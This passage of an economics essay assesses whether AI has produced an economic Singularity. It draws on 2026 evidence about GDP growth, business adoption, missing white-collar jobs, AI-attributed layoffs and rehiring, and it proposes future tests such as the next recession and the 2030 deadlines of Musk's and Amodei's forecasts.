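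All of this is the effect of *building* AI, but an economic Singularity would have to come from what AI does once it is running. There is no sign of one in the world economy as a whole. It grew by an average of 2.9% a year between 2023 and 2025, slightly slower than its 3.2% in the 2010s, according to the writer Richard Hanania's comparison of World Bank figures, cited in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

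### Who uses AI, and does it pay?

A quarter of US businesses used AI by late 2026, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share was above 60%. The overall share was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. But a firm counts if it uses AI in any business function, so a firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot counts as much as one that has automated its accounts.

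Profits may be a better guide to whether AI is doing valuable work. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 37% of surveyed companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. The survey relies on managers' judgement of what AI did, and it can't show whether the effect grew at companies that already had one. Still, if AI were transforming business in general, more companies would probably have noticed an effect by August.

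### Missing jobs

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in November in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

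The report names AI only as a possible cause. In April 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and few companies could have replaced anyone with it, so something else probably started the decline. Interest rates had risen sharply, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI may have become the main cause later, but a comparison with an old trend can't show whether or when it did.

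The evidence about young people is somewhat better. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Comparing them with peers rules out causes that affect everyone of that age, such as a weak economy, but not causes that affect the same occupations, such as cutbacks at software companies. A gap this large is probably due partly to AI, but as the title indicates, it has not spread to workers in general.

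Companies attributed only a small share of layoffs to AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, while US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September alone. The count excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It could also be too high, because chief executives may prefer to blame AI rather than admit that sales are poor. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs linked to data centres were 319,000 above their normal trend, although those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

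In the third quarter, the economy grew fast but hiring was slow, at an average of 63,000 jobs a month. One would expect that early in a wave of automation, but also if fewer people were available to hire, and Baker mentions that deportations have made construction workers scarce.

### Companies that rehire

Marcus argues that if AI had reached the Singularity, companies wouldn't be rehiring people. He calls this rehiring the Klarna Effect, after the Swedish payments company, which boasted that AI was doing the work of hundreds of customer service staff and later resumed hiring people. In the summer of 2026 he quoted a Wall Street Journal report that some large employers were planning to add staff again, in some cases after layoffs, partly because of "the costs and limitations of AI".

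This is good evidence against AI that is better than people at all intellectual work, because an employer with such AI would have little need to rehire the staff it had dismissed. It is weaker evidence about anything else. A company that fires ten people and rehires three has still replaced seven. Some of the employers also objected to the cost of AI, which can fall quickly, and the report came out before the stronger models released in the autumn. The rehiring has been too small to show up in total payrolls, which fell by 6,000 in November.

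Rehiring also isn't direct evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development. An AI could be very useful to a few hundred researchers at Anthropic and still be a disappointing replacement for an insurance company's call-centre staff.

### How long can the effects lag behind?

Axios argues that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to reorganise and workers have to learn when to trust the systems. At some software firms, for example, slow code review absorbed most of the gain from coding agents. Similarly, factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they first had to abandon layouts designed around a single steam engine.

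Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman's economists found companies tend to save automation layoffs for downturns. Routine jobs, such as clerical work, shrank as a share of US employment in four downturns between the early 1980s and 2020, and that share never recovered. Goldman therefore expects about another year of calm before AI has a larger effect.

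Hanania suggests that managers are also slow to replace workers with AI because they like having people to boss around and someone to share the blame when things go wrong. If he is right, the delay might never end at some companies unless a competitor without such managers takes their customers.

The argument from lag is hard to test at first because, for a while, a delay looks exactly like Nordhaus's case of low elasticity, in which better computing gradually stops mattering. One way to tell them apart is to watch the firms that adopted AI first. If the problem is only delay, productivity and profits in computing and publishing should grow faster than in the rest of the economy well before the national figures rise. If growth at those firms is also ordinary, the limit is probably something that AI can't yet replace.

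Interest rates are another check, because investors can react to expected growth before businesses reorganise to use AI. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. Musk's advice about retirement would have this effect if many people took it. The interest rate on ten-year US government debt rose by about one percentage point over the year, and Baker reports that most people attribute this mainly to spending on AI, though he isn't sure. If investors had been confident of double-digit growth, the rise would probably have been several times larger. Investors could be wrong, as most forecasters of AI were.

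Musk himself can't use the argument for long, because he gave his growth forecast a deadline, which already allows for any delay he expected. The first estimate of growth for April to June 2027 should come out at the end of that July. Goldman forecasts growth of 2.4% for all of 2027, so at least one of the two forecasts will be badly wrong.

For everyone else, the next recession is the best test. If companies cut white-collar jobs and don't restore them in the recovery, Goldman's version will look right. If the jobs come back, it will be hard to argue that AI could already do them before the recession. If there is no recession, the end of 2030 is a reasonable deadline for judging, because two predictions will have run out by then. In May 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, a period that ends in May 2030. Musk's five years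 for triple-digit growth end that December.

The forty years that electricity took are a weak reason to allow more time after that. Electricity couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI that is better than people at all intellectual work should be able to plan its own introduction, or run a new company that has no old habits to change. The more capable AI is supposed to be, the shorter the delay should be. If the economy still looks ordinary in 2031, the long delay will itself be evidence that there was no superintelligence.
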